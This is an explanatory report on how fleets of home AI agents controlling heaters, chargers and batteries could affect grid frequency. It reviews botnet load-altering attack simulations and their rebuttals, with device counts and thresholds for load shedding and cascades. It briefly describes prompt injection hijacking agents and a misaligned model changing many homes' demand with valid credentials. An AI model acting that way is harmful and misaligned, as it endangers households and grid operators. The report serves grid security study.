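# Hijacked fleets of home AI agents and the power grid: threat models and evidence

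## How home AI agents are connected to the power grid

A home AI agent is an AI system that acts for a household, including by operating the household's connected devices. It might answer messages and order groceries, but it might also turn down the heating or decide when the car charges, which gives it some control over the home's electricity use. The amount of power involved in one home is trivial next to a national power system. But many agents may run on the same AI model or take their instructions through the same service, so a single fault or intruder could in principle change the electricity use of many homes at once.

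A fleet is a set of many agents or devices that one party, service or model can direct. Its physical leverage is the amount of electric power, in megawatts (millions of watts), that it can change at once, relative to what the grid can absorb. Much of the published evidence on such leverage comes from security research on botnets, which are sets of compromised internet-connected devices under one attacker's command. An attack that uses a botnet to change electricity demand is called a load-altering attack. *Grid Shock* (Dabrowski, Ullrich and Weippl, 2017) and *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) both simulated such attacks and reached quite different conclusions about how bad the result would be. Their simulations include ordinary computers and appliances but not AI agents, so applying them to agents requires knowing how an agent connects to an appliance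 and what a grid does when demand jumps.

### From an instruction to an appliance

The home devices that matter to the grid are those that heat, cool, charge or store energy. A car charger draws several thousand watts, while a lamp draws only a few. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) lists smart heat pumps, car charging stations and home energy management systems as examples of high-power equipment that people now control over the internet, and Huang and colleagues add air conditioners and water heaters. Most of these appliances can also shift their consumption by an hour or so with little inconvenience, because a tank of water stays hot and a car sits parked all night. Electricity companies value that flexibility, which is one reason the appliances are connected to the internet.

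Home batteries and solar panels differ somewhat because they can send power out of the house. Both produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current for the grid. Some companies coordinate many home batteries or appliances as if they were a power station. The industry calls this useful kind of fleet a virtual power plant.

Suppose a householder tells an agent to charge the car by seven in the morning as cheaply as possible. Usually the AI model runs in a data centre. It receives the request and a list of the devices it may operate, and produces a structured command that names the charger, the action and the time. The software around the model checks that the household has allowed this action, then sends the command to the charger manufacturer's cloud service, along with a digital token that the householder granted when setting up the agent. The cloud service checks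 the token, looks up the right charger and sends the command over a connection that the charger keeps open through the home broadband. The charger's built-in software applies its safety limits, such as a maximum current, and switches the power on. A status message returns by the same route. Some homes have a local hub that passes commands to appliances without the manufacturer's cloud, though the agent may still run outside the home.

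An intruder who takes over a charger controls only that charger. Access to the manufacturer's cloud service could extend that control to every charger the service manages, and access to the agent's model or its provider could extend it to chargers from different manufacturers. The grid operator is normally not part of this chain. It sees the combined effect of all appliances on power flows and frequency, but usually has no record of which software caused it.

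### Hijacked and misaligned fleets

A hijacked fleet is one that serves an attacker instead of its owners. The attacker can steal passwords, break into a cloud service or exploit a fault in the appliances, as botnet operators have done for years. AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Experimenters have shown this on real assistants.

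In a misaligned fleet, the agents pursue aims that neither their developer nor their users intended, without any outside attacker. The cause is either how the developer trained the model or how the model applies that training to a new situation. Every password and token in the chain is valid, so a security team looking for a break-in would find none.

A sudden extra megawatt of demand slows generators by the same amount whether a hijacker or a misaligned model caused it, but the defences differ. Against a hijacker, a company can revoke stolen credentials and fix the vulnerability, whereas it must restrict or withdraw a misaligned model itself. Copies of one model can share the same fault, so the problem may appear in many homes without the work an attacker would need to do to recruit them. We can't tell from how home agents are connected to the grid whether current models have aims that would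 lead them to interfere with electricity.

Many devices can also switch on or off at once without an attacker or a misbehaving AI. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, warned that this could happen with smart tariffs, which vary the price of electricity through the day. Ofgem, the energy regulator, commissioned the review of NESO, the National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's grid. If many appliances respond to the same price, they may all switch at the start of the same market period and produce a large step in demand. Bell recommended that the industry investigate, and suggested small random delays on individual devices as one remedy. Home agents that all choose the cheapest hour to save their owners money would tend to cause the same step in demand.

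### Why supply and demand must match

Power stations have to generate electricity at the moment customers use it, except for what batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can supply. Operators match supply to demand partly by forecasting. They can forecast well because, as Dabrowski and colleagues put it, for each consumer who turns a light bulb off there is most likely another who turns one on. The random swings in the combined demand of independent households grow only with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many homes produce about ten times the fluctuation. When devices act together, a hundred times as many produce a hundred times the change, which is why a fleet can matter to a grid when the same appliances, used separately, do not.

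Forecast errors change the grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles. The nominal rate is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators in conventional power stations spin in step with this frequency. When customers draw more power than the stations' engines and turbines supply, some of the generators' energy of motion is converted to electricity, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When there is too much supply, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. A fleet that switched appliances on would therefore lower the frequency, while one that switched them off would raise it.

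All the machines on one synchronous grid share this frequency. Dabrowski and colleagues point out that the current in a socket in Athens alternates in step with the current in Lisbon. A power shortfall in one country therefore slows generators in every country on the grid, and they all help to correct it.

### The first seconds: inertia

In the first moment after an imbalance between supply and demand, the heavy spinning generators keep turning, and the energy in their motion automatically covers the gap. Engineers call this stored energy inertia. The more inertia a grid has, the more slowly its frequency changes.

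A short formula gives the initial rate of change:

$$\text{initial rate of change of frequency} = \frac{\text{imbalance} \times \text{nominal frequency}}{2 \times \text{stored energy}}$$

The factor of two appears because the energy in a spinning mass varies with the square of its speed. A machine that loses 1% of its energy therefore slows by only about 0.5%.

In an ordinary failure, a power station producing 1,000 megawatts might stop without warning on a 50 hertz grid whose remaining machines store 100,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. (A megawatt-second is one megawatt for one second.) The formula gives a frequency fall of 1,000 × 50 ÷ (2 × 100,000), or 0.25 hertz per second, before any control acts. A hand calculation gives the same result. In the first second, the machines have to supply the missing 1,000 megawatt-seconds, which is 1% of their store, so they slow by half of 1%, or 0.25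 hertz on a 50 hertz grid.

Those numbers are close to Britain's. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved a reduction in the minimum inertia that NESO must maintain from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (equivalent here to 120,000 and 102,000 megawatt-seconds). Before an earlier cut, the minimum was 140. For the same 1,000-megawatt failure, the formula gives an initial fall of about 0.18 hertz per second at 140 and about 0.245 at 102. NESO wanted the change to save money. When wind and solar farms supply most of the power, it has to pay other plants to run just to keep enough heavy machinery turning, and it estimated that the lower minimum would save up to £96 million a year.

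A grid with less inertia is not necessarily weaker. Bell argues that inertia is very useful but not strictly essential, because any store of energy will do if it is large enough and the grid can draw on it quickly enough. Batteries increasingly do this in Britain, and the approved policy pairs the lower minimum for inertia with an extra 200 megawatts of fast battery-type response. Relying on batteries does make the grid more dependent on control equipment working correctly within a second or so, whereas a heavy rotor needs no software.

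The speed at which frequency falls matters as well as how far it falls. Many small generators have a protection device that disconnects them if frequency changes too fast, because a very fast change can mean that a fault has cut them off from the main grid. If they disconnect when they haven't been cut off, the shortage gets worse. Maksud and Lakshminarayana give Britain's traditional limit as 0.125 hertz per second for more than half a second, and describe a programme that is raising it to 0.5 hertz per second, and to 1 in some places. The worked example's rate of 0.25 hertz per second would have exceeded the traditional limit if it lasted more than half a second, but it is well below the new ones.

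The formula treats the whole grid as a single machine and describes only the first instant after a disturbance. Huang and colleagues note that single-machine models cannot show a grid splitting into separate islands or how each generator's protection will react, and both determine whether a large disturbance spreads.

### The next seconds and minutes: reserves

If a grid's frequency fell steadily by 0.25 hertz per second, it would drop from 50 hertz to 48.8 hertz in about five seconds. Britain begins to disconnect customers at that level, so the next stage has to be fast. Operators hold reserve, which is generation, storage or demand that stands ready to correct an imbalance. They hold it in several layers because the quickest sources are expensive and often cannot run for long.

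Primary control acts first, within seconds. A governor in each participating power station measures the frequency and changes the station's output in proportion to how far the frequency is from its nominal value. All the participating stations on the synchronous grid do this simultaneously and without instructions. The response shrinks as the deviation shrinks, so it halts a fall in frequency without fully reversing it. Customers' equipment also helps slightly, since many motors draw less power when they turn more slowly. Dabrowski and colleagues put this effect at about 1% of demand per hertz on the continental European grid.

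Batteries in Britain respond in a similar way, but faster. In NESO's Dynamic Containment service, a battery's output rises as frequency moves away from 50 hertz and reaches full power when the difference is half a hertz. When the Viking Link undersea cable failed, inertia and then batteries responded within about a second, according to EDF Energy.

Secondary control then takes over, starting after about 30 seconds on the continental grid and taking some minutes to reach full strength. Each national or regional operator compares the power crossing its borders with the planned exchange to work out whether the imbalance arose in its own area. If it did, the operator raises generation there until frequency returns to nominal. Tertiary control, which operators can direct by hand, replaces the faster reserves so they are free for the next incident.

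ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, also uses slower reserves. Its *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) require generators in one reserve service to reach their assigned output within ten minutes and hold it for at least an hour. Generators in a slower service have 30 minutes and are expected to hold their output for at least four hours. Customers can sell up to half of the ten-minute reserve by agreeing to cut their consumption on instruction. Grid operators therefore already use remote control of demand to protect the grid, which complicates any proposal to make homes safer just by forbidding it.

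### The N-1 rule

The amount of reserve a grid needs depends on which failures its operator plans to withstand. The common standard is the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N components, such as generators and transmission lines, to keep serving its customers after losing any one of them. ERCOT's version requires that, outside a declared emergency, no credible single failure cause an uncontrolled breakup of the grid, overloads or voltage problems that operators cannot correct in time, or (with a few listed exceptions) any loss of supply to customers.

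Britain's standard lists "secured events" that the operator must be able to withstand. These include single failures, such as the loss of a large power source, and faults that take out two circuits together. For such rarer events, the standard allows disconnection of up to 1,500 megawatts.

The N-1 rule is a natural benchmark for how much a fleet could physically affect the grid. A grid that can withstand the loss of a 1,000-megawatt station can, as far as frequency is concerned, also absorb a sudden 1,000-megawatt rise in demand. It should handle the rise in demand slightly better, because losing a station also removes that station's spinning mass. But the rule covers only listed equipment failures, which do not include thousands of appliances acting together. Bell observes that security standards usually assume without examination that the risk from unlisted events and combinations of events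 is small. Huang and colleagues say that the industry has given large-scale events such as cyberattacks low priority because they are unlikely and preparing for them costs more than responding to them.

NESO does not protect the British grid against every combination of simultaneous failures, and it told Ofgem that doing so would double its spending on Dynamic Containment. It calculates that frequency should drop below 49.2 hertz about once in 23 years under the new policy, compared with once in 7.3 years before. Neither figure includes the chance that somebody deliberately causes a disturbance. Bell accepted the general approach but found that NESO had not presented its evidence clearly enough for outsiders to be confident of the risk. Ofgem rejected the plan in December 2025, then approved it in May 2026 with a supplementary report.

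The N-1 rule also applies only to the high-voltage network. Homes connect to local distribution networks, which mostly branch like a tree, with only one route to each customer. A fault there may black out a neighbourhood, but crews can usually restore power without much trouble.

### When reserves are not enough

If frequency keeps falling, automatic load shedding disconnects some customers, according to a preset plan, to prevent a wider collapse. Relays on the network each measure frequency and open circuits at preset values. They do this in stages, each removing a block of demand so that the grid can recover before the next. European law requires such a scheme, and the text remains in British law as *Measures of the System Defence Plan*. Operators must also arrange for generators' own emergency response to start before any customers lose power, if frequency is falling slowly enough.

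A turbine can be damaged if it runs too far from its design speed, so its protection eventually disconnects it. When the grid is already short of supply, losing a generator makes frequency fall faster, and more generators reach their limits. Grid codes therefore require generators to stay connected through moderate disturbances, and they set the load-shedding stages within the frequency range where generators must stay connected.

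NESO's *Connection Conditions* (2024) set that range for older British power stations, and parallel conditions cover newer ones. The table lists the British values beside those for Texas and Germany.

| Step as frequency falls | Germany (2017 figures) | Great Britain | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal frequency | 50 Hz | 50 Hz | 60 Hz |
| Early limits and actions | 49.8 Hz: alert, start extra plant, disconnect pumps | 49.8 Hz: edge of normal operation; 49.5 Hz: lower statutory limit | 59.5 Hz: slow extra stages, which shed up to 4.5% of demand if frequency stays low for 150 seconds |
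| First main stage of automatic load shedding | 49.0 Hz: 10–15% of demand | 48.8 Hz: first of eight stages | 59.3 Hz: at least 5% of demand |
| Later stages | 48.7 Hz: a further 10–15%; 48.4 Hz: a further 15–25% | Seven more stages at progressively lower frequencies | 59.1, 58.9, 58.7 and 58.5 Hz: at least 25% in total by the last |
| Generators | 47.5 Hz: all power stations disconnect | Must stay on for at least 90 minutes down to 47.5 Hz, and at least 20 seconds between 47.5 and 47 Hz | Must stay on above 59.4 Hz; may disconnect after 9 minutes at 59.4 Hz, 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, 2 seconds at 58.0 Hz, and at once at 57.5 Hz |
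| Source | Dabrowski and colleagues | NESO; Bell; Maksud and Lakshminarayana | ERCOT |

The figures in the German column are much older than the others, so they illustrate how a staged scheme works but are not a reliable guide to today's relay settings. Both Maksud and Lakshminarayana's 2025 paper and Bell's 2026 review give 48.8 hertz as the British starting point.

The Texas values come from the rules dated August 2026, which also contain a replacement table for use no earlier than 1 October 2026. The replacement keeps the same five frequencies but requires shedding 5% of demand at each, whereas the earlier version required no additional shedding at the second and fourth stages. The replacement also adds a minimum delay of six cycles, a tenth of a second, before a relay may act. The Texas generator limits in the table apply mainly to conventional plant, and large solar and wind farms and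 batteries follow separate limits. National rules were changing at about the same time. Texas RE's *Main Articles* (2026) gave 1 October as the date when a new standard for protection settings, PRC-024-4, would replace the old one.

Texas starts shedding customers after a much smaller percentage drop in frequency than Germany or Britain. Its first main stage comes at 1.2% below nominal, against 2% in Germany and 2.4% in Britain. A threshold from one country is therefore a poor guide to another's, and a simulated attack that triggers load shedding on one grid might not do so on another.

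### Load shedding and system blackout

Load shedding protects the grid and is nearly the opposite of an uncontrolled grid failure, although households lose power in both and news reports tend to call both blackouts. The operator chooses in advance which circuits to disconnect, and Huang and colleagues note that the selection avoids safety-critical users such as hospitals. The rest of the grid stays energised, so operators can reconnect the affected customers once there is enough generation to supply them.

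A system blackout is the collapse of a whole grid. Restarting the grid is difficult because most power stations need outside electricity to start up. Operators begin with the few that do not, use them to energise nearby lines and stations, and rebuild the network piece by piece while keeping supply and demand in balance. This process is called a black start, and Huang and colleagues say it takes days.

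Britain's disturbance of 9 August 2019 was a load-shedding event. It triggered automatic disconnection and affected over a million customers, but the grid kept running. The Iberian outage of April 2025 was a system blackout. In *NESO’s North Hyde report*, the UK government attributes it to a cascade of events and problems with voltage control. A grid can thus collapse for reasons that have little to do with an initial shortage of power, and load shedding may not save it in such a case.

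Operators can also instruct network companies to disconnect customers. NESO's *Final Modification Report GC0176* (2026) proposes rules for rotating cuts during a forecast shortage, such as one on a winter evening. Network companies would get seven to eight hours' notice and would share the cuts among blocks of customers so that nobody loses power repeatedly. This process is far too slow for a sudden imbalance, when relays have to act in a fraction of a second.

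Automatic load shedding is not certain to work either. Many of the circuits that relays disconnect now include solar panels and other small generators, so disconnecting a circuit removes some supply along with the demand and helps the grid less than planners intended. Bell considers it an open question whether the current British scheme could prevent a collapse on a grid with low inertia and a lot of such generation, and he called for an industry-wide review during 2026. ERCOT's rules partly address this problem by generally keeping registered small generators and batteries off the circuits that relays will disconnect.

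## The view that hijacked appliances could black out a grid

Since 2017, security researchers have argued that someone who hijacked enough appliances could cut off power across a region or a whole country. Their argument starts with how grid operators use the weather, the season and the time of day to forecast demand. As *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) describes, operators assume that consumers will collectively behave much as they did before in similar conditions, but this holds only while households act independently.

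A botnet removes that independence. Dabrowski, Ullrich and Weippl (2018), in *Botnets causing blackouts*, stress that the attacker would not need a "smart grid" (one with built-in communications), because the internet already reaches enough equipment that uses power.

The attacker also wouldn't have to break into anything the grid operator owns. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the intruders sent malware by email, stole passwords and eventually got into the power companies' control systems. Appliances belong to customers, and Soltan and colleagues consider them much less protected than those control systems.

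Soltan and colleagues also doubt that the N-1 rule would help much. They argue that a grid might survive the loss of its largest generator and still overload its lines when demand rises by less than that generator's output. An operator can check in advance how power would flow if a particular station failed, but a rise in demand at thousands of places produces a pattern of flows that nobody has checked.

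Recent events support the claim that separate electricity loads can stop behaving independently. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States led customers' equipment, mostly in data centres, to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. The data centres' protection systems had reacted to the same disturbance in the same way, without any attack. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, warned operators to expect more such losses as data centres multiply. The American Public Power Association quoted NERC as saying that planners had prepared for large losses of generation "but not for such significant simultaneous load losses". PJM, which runs the grid in that area, reported a similar event in February 2025 and has since had a larger one.

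The 2024 event gives little support to the rest of the argument, though. According to Power Magazine, frequency rose from 60 hertz to only 60.047 and settled within four minutes. Showing that demand can move in unison is therefore not enough. The researchers also had to show that a botnet could move enough of it to matter, and for that they used simulation.

### Ordinary computers on the European grid

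Dabrowski and colleagues investigated whether such an attack could work with the devices people already owned in 2017, which were mostly computers. They first tested an office computer, a gaming computer, a monitor and a small laser printer in a laboratory. They ran demanding software on the computers and measured the current at the wall socket. They measured it there because a computer's power supply contains components that store a little charge, which might have smoothed out sudden changes before they reached the grid.

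The smoothing was slight, and both computers raised their consumption within a fraction of a second. The printer drew about 1,100 watts while heating up. Hard disks made almost no difference, since most of their power keeps the disks spinning.

The researchers combined these measurements with published figures for other equipment to estimate how much demand an average infected computer could add under three assumed mixes of devices. They then divided two target amounts of power by each average, which gave their published range of 2.5 to 9.8 million infected computers.

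| Assumed mix of devices | Average added demand per infected computer | Infections for 3,000 MW | Infections for 4,500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, screens and printers | 458 watts | 6.5 million | 9.8 million |
| The same, plus some smart thermostats | 778 watts | 3.9 million | 5.8 million |
| More home and gaming computers, plus thermostats and other appliances | 1,201 watts | 2.5 million | 3.7 million |

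A small number of thermostats has a large effect on the estimate. In the second mix, the researchers assumed only four thermostats for every hundred infected computers, but each controlled 8,000 watts of electric heating. That adds an average of 320 watts per infected computer, more than two-thirds as much as all the computing equipment combined. The thermostats are the more relevant part of the estimate for home AI agents, because an agent is more likely to control the heating than the graphics card.

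Dabrowski and colleagues simulated how such a change would affect the synchronous grid of continental Europe. Their model treats the whole grid as a single spinning mass with one frequency. It includes the slight natural fall in demand as frequency drops, and up to 3,000 megawatts of primary control. The real grid's rules require enough primary reserve to cover a sudden loss of that size, called the "reference incident". The model leaves out secondary control because it starts too late to affect the first seconds.

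The paper tests sudden rises in demand of up to 10,500 megawatts and counts an attack as successful if frequency falls to 49 hertz, where load shedding begins. With mostly conventional power stations running, a successful attack required a rise of between 6,000 and 10,500 megawatts, depending on how much power the grid was producing. A smaller rise was enough on a grid with less inertia. The paper gives 4,500 megawatts as enough under the conditions most favourable to the attacker.

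These results do not fit the headline range well. The figure of 2.5 million infections assumes the mix of devices that draws the most power and a target of 3,000 megawatts, the amount the grid's primary reserve is meant to cover. In the simulation, no sudden rise in demand that small pushed the frequency down to 49 hertz. The lowest estimate in the table that matches the simulated result for a sudden rise is 3.7 million infections. The figure of 9.8 million is not a true upper limit either, because it assumes a target of 4,500 megawatts and the simulated grid often withstood more than that.

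Dabrowski and colleagues count an attack as successful if the frequency reaches 49 hertz, but this is not a system blackout, because load shedding would leave the grid running. They did not simulate what happens after that point, and they note that nearly all large outages have involved failures that spread. The outcome could be worse than their model shows, but the model gives no evidence that it would be.

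They noted that the largest past botnets are estimated to have infected up to 50 million computers worldwide. They thought a botnet large enough for such an attack was within reach, but accepted that the attack would not be feasible in every case.

### Nine buses and three generators

Soltan and colleagues reached much smaller device counts, partly because they began with appliances that use far more power than a computer. Soltan told Wolff (2018), in *Electrical Engineering*, that the idea came from conversations about Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices that made many websites inaccessible on the US East Coast in 2016. He wondered what would have happened if those devices had used a lot of electricity. In the resulting paper, he and his colleagues use figures of 1,000 watts for an air conditioner and 5,000 for an electric water heater. They put the air conditioning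 controlled by North America's smart thermostats at 35,000 megawatts. They also list voice assistants such as Amazon Echo and Google Home among the devices through which an intruder could control appliances.

The researchers studied frequency and transmission lines separately, with different models. Simulating frequency requires data on how each generator speeds up, slows down and responds to its governor. They could not find a large real grid for which academic researchers could get this data, so they used a standard teaching and research model with nine buses, the junctions where lines, generators or customers connect.

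This model has three generators and a demand of 315 megawatts, which is divided among three of the buses. Two of the generators have inertia. The third has none and adjusts its output to make the equations balance. The grid's nominal frequency is 60 hertz, and the researchers assumed that protective relays would disconnect a generator if the frequency fell below 58.2 hertz or rose above 61.2.

They then added 30 megawatts of demand at each of the three load buses, raising total demand by about 30%. Frequency fell past the lower limit, the relays disconnected every generator, and the simulated grid shut down in less than ten seconds. The added 90 megawatts equal the demand of about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. When demand rose by around 20%, the outcome depended on how much inertia the researchers had given the generators.

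Those device counts are small because the modelled grid is tiny. It is loosely based on the grid of western North America, which serves over 90 million people. WECC (2026), the organisation that oversees the real grid's reliability, puts its peak demand at 168,200 megawatts, more than 500 times the demand in the model. Texas A&M University's *WSCC 9-Bus System*, the model's download page, describes it as a "simple approximation" and states that the data do not represent any actual grid.

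A nine-bus result does not transfer to a national grid, even if the number of devices is scaled up in proportion to the grid's size. The 30% figure depends on the model's particular inertia, governors and relay settings. A real grid has many more generators to share a disturbance, as well as load shedding meant to act before the generators disconnect.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that air conditioners can take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, but the simulated collapse was over in less than ten. The figure of 90,000 air conditioners therefore depends on a faster rise in demand than those machines may be able to produce. The experiment does show that if demand jumps far enough before the governors can respond, protective relays can disconnect the generators the grid needs to recover.

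### One percent of Polish demand

The most alarming result in *BlackIoT* concerns Poland and does not require a large fall in frequency. Suppose demand rises modestly and the generators' primary control raises supply to match. The extra power still has to travel from the generators to the customers. It divides among the available lines according to the laws of electric circuits, regardless of how much each line can safely carry. If a line is overloaded, a relay disconnects it to prevent damage. Its power then moves to other lines, some of which may overload in turn, in what engineers call a cascading failure.

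To simulate it, the researchers used data on the Polish transmission grid that come with MATPOWER, a free program for calculating power flows. Their model of the summer 2008 peak has 3,120 buses, 3,693 lines and about 21,000 megawatts of demand. They raised demand by 1% at every load bus and assumed all generators would share the increase in proportion to their capacity. Then they calculated the new flows, removed the lines that failed and calculated again.

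The initial rise in demand was 210 megawatts, or about 210,000 air conditioners, a number the paper equates to 1.5% of households in Poland. After five rounds, 263 lines had failed and 86% of demand was unmet. This is the best evidence for the view, because the model describes a real national transmission network and the disturbance is much smaller than the loss of a large power station. In the same year, Soltan told Wolff that 200,000 compromised devices could cause some damage "if the grid is not prepared properly".

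That condition matters a great deal. Soltan and colleagues ran the same test on a model of Poland's summer 2004 peak, with 2,736 buses and 18,000 megawatts of demand. The 1% rise caused one line to fail, and nobody lost power. A 10% rise disabled 11 lines and cut off 46% of demand, roughly half the loss that a 1% rise caused in the newer case.

The researchers suggest that the lines in the 2008 case were already busier. More of them carried over 30% of their capacity, while the 2004 case had about 10% more lines that were nearly idle. Other possible reasons they give are the layout of the grid and the location of the running generators. Whatever the explanation, the result depends heavily on the state of the grid beforehand, so 1% extra demand is not a general threshold for bringing down a national grid.

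The history of the data is another reason for caution. *Case Study of Enhancing the MATPOWER Polish Electric Grid* (Snodgrass, Kunkolienkar and colleagues, 2022) explains that Roman Korab, one of the paper's co-authors, created the Polish cases during doctoral research on electricity prices. He had to relax some constraints and correct errors before the calculations worked. One line, for example, had a limit of 10 in the original data when the correct value was 100. Korab fixed that error, but an uncorrected one like it could make a line fail in a simulated cascade when the real line would be nowhere near overload.

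Snodgrass and colleagues date the underlying network to 2000–2005. In the winter 2003–04 case they examined, coal plants made up about 25,300 of the 31,700 megawatts of generating capacity. The cases therefore describe a grid from two decades ago, before most of the smart appliances in the argument existed.

The Polish cases also contain only steady-state data, with no inertia or governors, so simulations on them can follow power from line to line but cannot show changes in frequency. The nine-bus model has the opposite weakness. *BlackIoT* therefore never showed one realistic grid going through both kinds of failure. Snodgrass and colleagues later added generator dynamics to a Polish case, using templates from western North America. When they disconnected its largest generator, the frequency oscillations soon died away. This standard N-1 test did not show how the model would respond to a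 rise in demand across the whole grid.

Soltan and colleagues said the cascades in *BlackIoT* may show only the worst case, because they had not fully accounted for existing controls such as preventive load shedding. Huang and colleagues later based much of their rebuttal on such protections. Soltan's team also noted that public data may not represent other grids, and that all the hijacked appliances would have to be on the same power system. A botnet that attacks websites can use devices anywhere in the world. For these reasons, Soltan's team asked grid operators, who have the detailed data, to run the analysis themselves and include such attacks in their planning.

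### Higher costs without a blackout

A hijacked fleet could also raise the cost of supplying electricity without causing a blackout. If it pushed demand above the forecast, the grid operator would have to buy power from reserve generators, which usually charge more than the stations already scheduled. Soltan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this to benefit a company that owns such generators.

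They tested the idea on the 2004 Polish model after raising initial demand by 10%, which left the scheduled generators close to full output, and increasing the capacity of the lines so that none would overload. In the worst case, a further 5% rise in demand increased the cost of generation by about 20%. They estimated that this would require about a million devices.

Most of that increase comes from the price the researchers assumed for reserve power. They tried two formulas, in which $x$ is the output of a reserve generator in megawatts and the cost is in dollars per hour:

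$$c_1(x) = 100x \qquad\qquad c_2(x) = 5x^2 + 100x$$

At 100 megawatts, the first formula gives a cost of $10,000 an hour and the second $60,000. The second formula, which produced the 20% figure, is meant to include the cost of starting a reserve plant as well as its higher running costs. The most favourable combination of price and number of reserve plants gave an increase of about 5%, roughly the normal cost of supplying 5% more electricity. The experiment makes it plausible that an attack could cost money without causing an outage, but the 20% figure is weak evidence about actual prices in Poland or anywhere else.

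### A recent version of the argument

In 2018, Soltan told Wolff that these threats were "not critical now" but could become very critical in five or ten years. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) examines the threat in Sweden, where companies now coordinate batteries, heat pumps and car chargers to help balance the grid. It concludes that a disruptive attack would take a lot of power, but that the country's existing flexible capacity could be enough to cause national disruption. It cites an estimate of 1,747 megawatts for that capacity in 2025.

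Their simulation again uses the nine-bus model, though more carefully. They say it cannot exactly represent the Swedish grid, but they use it as a stand-in and checked its behaviour against three real incidents in which the grid suddenly lost 1,400, 1,675 and 2,130 megawatts. The researchers expressed each loss as a share of Swedish generation, from 8% to 12%, and raised demand in the model by the same share. They had also tried a more detailed 37-bus model based on Hawaii, but it matched the Swedish records less well.

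In all three simulations, frequency fell below 49.5 hertz. The largest rise in demand took it to 49.17 hertz, while the matching real incident reached 49.3 after starting slightly above normal. Frequency recovered in about 12 seconds in the model, compared with around 30 on the real grid. The model therefore estimates the size of the drop reasonably well but the recovery time poorly.

The real incidents also show that a "disruption" may be minor. Sweden's grid recovered from all three. In the largest, two nuclear reactors were among the generators that disconnected, but frequency stayed above 48.8 hertz, the level at which the grid would have started disconnecting customers automatically. Myrén and colleagues say that attacks of this size appear feasible with the capacity available in 2025, but the largest incident involved 2,130 megawatts, more than the 1,747 they cite as available. An attack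 the size of the smallest incident would need about four-fifths of that capacity, and they consider it unlikely that an attacker could control all of it.

Much of that capacity is not in homes. Large battery installations account for about 1,000 megawatts of it. The total may reach 8,000 megawatts by 2030, which would give an attacker more capacity to exploit, though over half of that would come from plants that make hydrogen.

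## The view that existing protections would contain an attack

The simulations that predicted blackouts described the attack in more detail than the grid's response. In 2019, Huang and colleagues focused on the response. They worked closely with the operator of a large North American grid and modelled the relays and automatic controls that act when demand jumps. They concluded that a botnet could force planned power cuts and might split the grid, but that a system blackout would be very hard to cause.

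Their program alternates between two calculations. The first simulates every generator through the seconds after a disturbance, and disconnects generators or customers when frequency crosses a relay's limit. Once the grid settles, the second calculation uses that end state to work out the power on each line, the voltage at each bus, and how long each affected relay would wait before acting. The program disconnects the equipment whose relay has the shortest delay, then returns to the first calculation. The loop ends when nothing more disconnects. If the first calculation can't reach a solution, the researchers count the case as a system blackout.

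Soltan and colleagues had run the two kinds of calculation on different grids, so they could not use the results of either to correct the other. Huang and colleagues thought this separation alone could produce wrong predictions, and used the same nine-bus model to show how.

### Three answers from one small grid

A 15% increase in demand at every load bus of the model pushed one line above its rated capacity in a calculation of line flows alone. A program that removes overloaded lines would report a single failure and leave the generators running.

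When they simulated frequency instead, the same 15% rise blacked out the whole grid. Frequency dropped below 58 hertz, and two seconds later the relays disconnected all three generators.

They then added automatic load shedding, with settings taken from the Texas rules of the time. At 59.3 hertz, relays disconnected 5% of demand. Frequency kept falling, and at 58.9 hertz the relays raised the total to 15%, which stopped the fall. No generator disconnected. Disconnecting demand also brought the flow on the overloaded line back below its capacity.

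Load shedding prevented a collapse because it starts at frequencies well above those at which generators disconnect quickly. The collapse of the nine-bus system in *BlackIoT* is therefore a poor prediction of how a protected grid would respond.

The attack in this example was still small. Its 15% rise in demand was half the rise that shut down the model in *BlackIoT*, and the load-shedding scheme could remove at most 25% of demand. The grid also survived by cutting off about as much demand as the attacker had added, so customers on those circuits lost power even though the attack was contained.

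### How long an overloaded line stays in service

Huang and colleagues also objected to the way *BlackIoT* handled transmission lines. In its simulations of the Polish grid, a line failed as soon as the calculated flow exceeded its rated capacity. A real line carrying too much power heats up and sags. It might then touch a tree or come too close to the ground, but it often keeps working. Operators may even deliberately overload lines in an emergency.

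The relay that protects a line allows for this by waiting, and it waits less when the overload is greater. The researchers used a standard formula for the delay in seconds:

$$T = \frac{0.14}{(I/I_{th})^{0.02} - 1}\,T_p$$

Here $I$ is the current in the line, $I_{th}$ is the threshold at which the relay starts to respond, and $T_p$ is a setting the relay's operator chooses. When the current is just above the threshold, the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, so the delay is long. As the current rises, the delay shrinks. Below the threshold the relay does not act.

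*BlackIoT* treats overloaded lines as failing instantly, which probably removes them too early. Huang and colleagues' model is more realistic, but its result depends on the threshold for disconnecting a line. For their large grid, they set it at twice the line's limit, so a line could carry almost double its limit and stay in service throughout the simulation. They acknowledged that a sagging line is exposed to faults but did not simulate such faults, so their model may keep some lines in service too long.

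### The Polish cascade and the N-1 rule

The Polish result surprised Huang and colleagues, because a grid that follows the N-1 rule should easily absorb a 1% rise in demand. Texas, for example, held at least 2,700 megawatts of reserve in case two nuclear units stopped at the same time. Its peak demand was then about 70,000 megawatts, so a 1% rise would have added about 700 megawatts.

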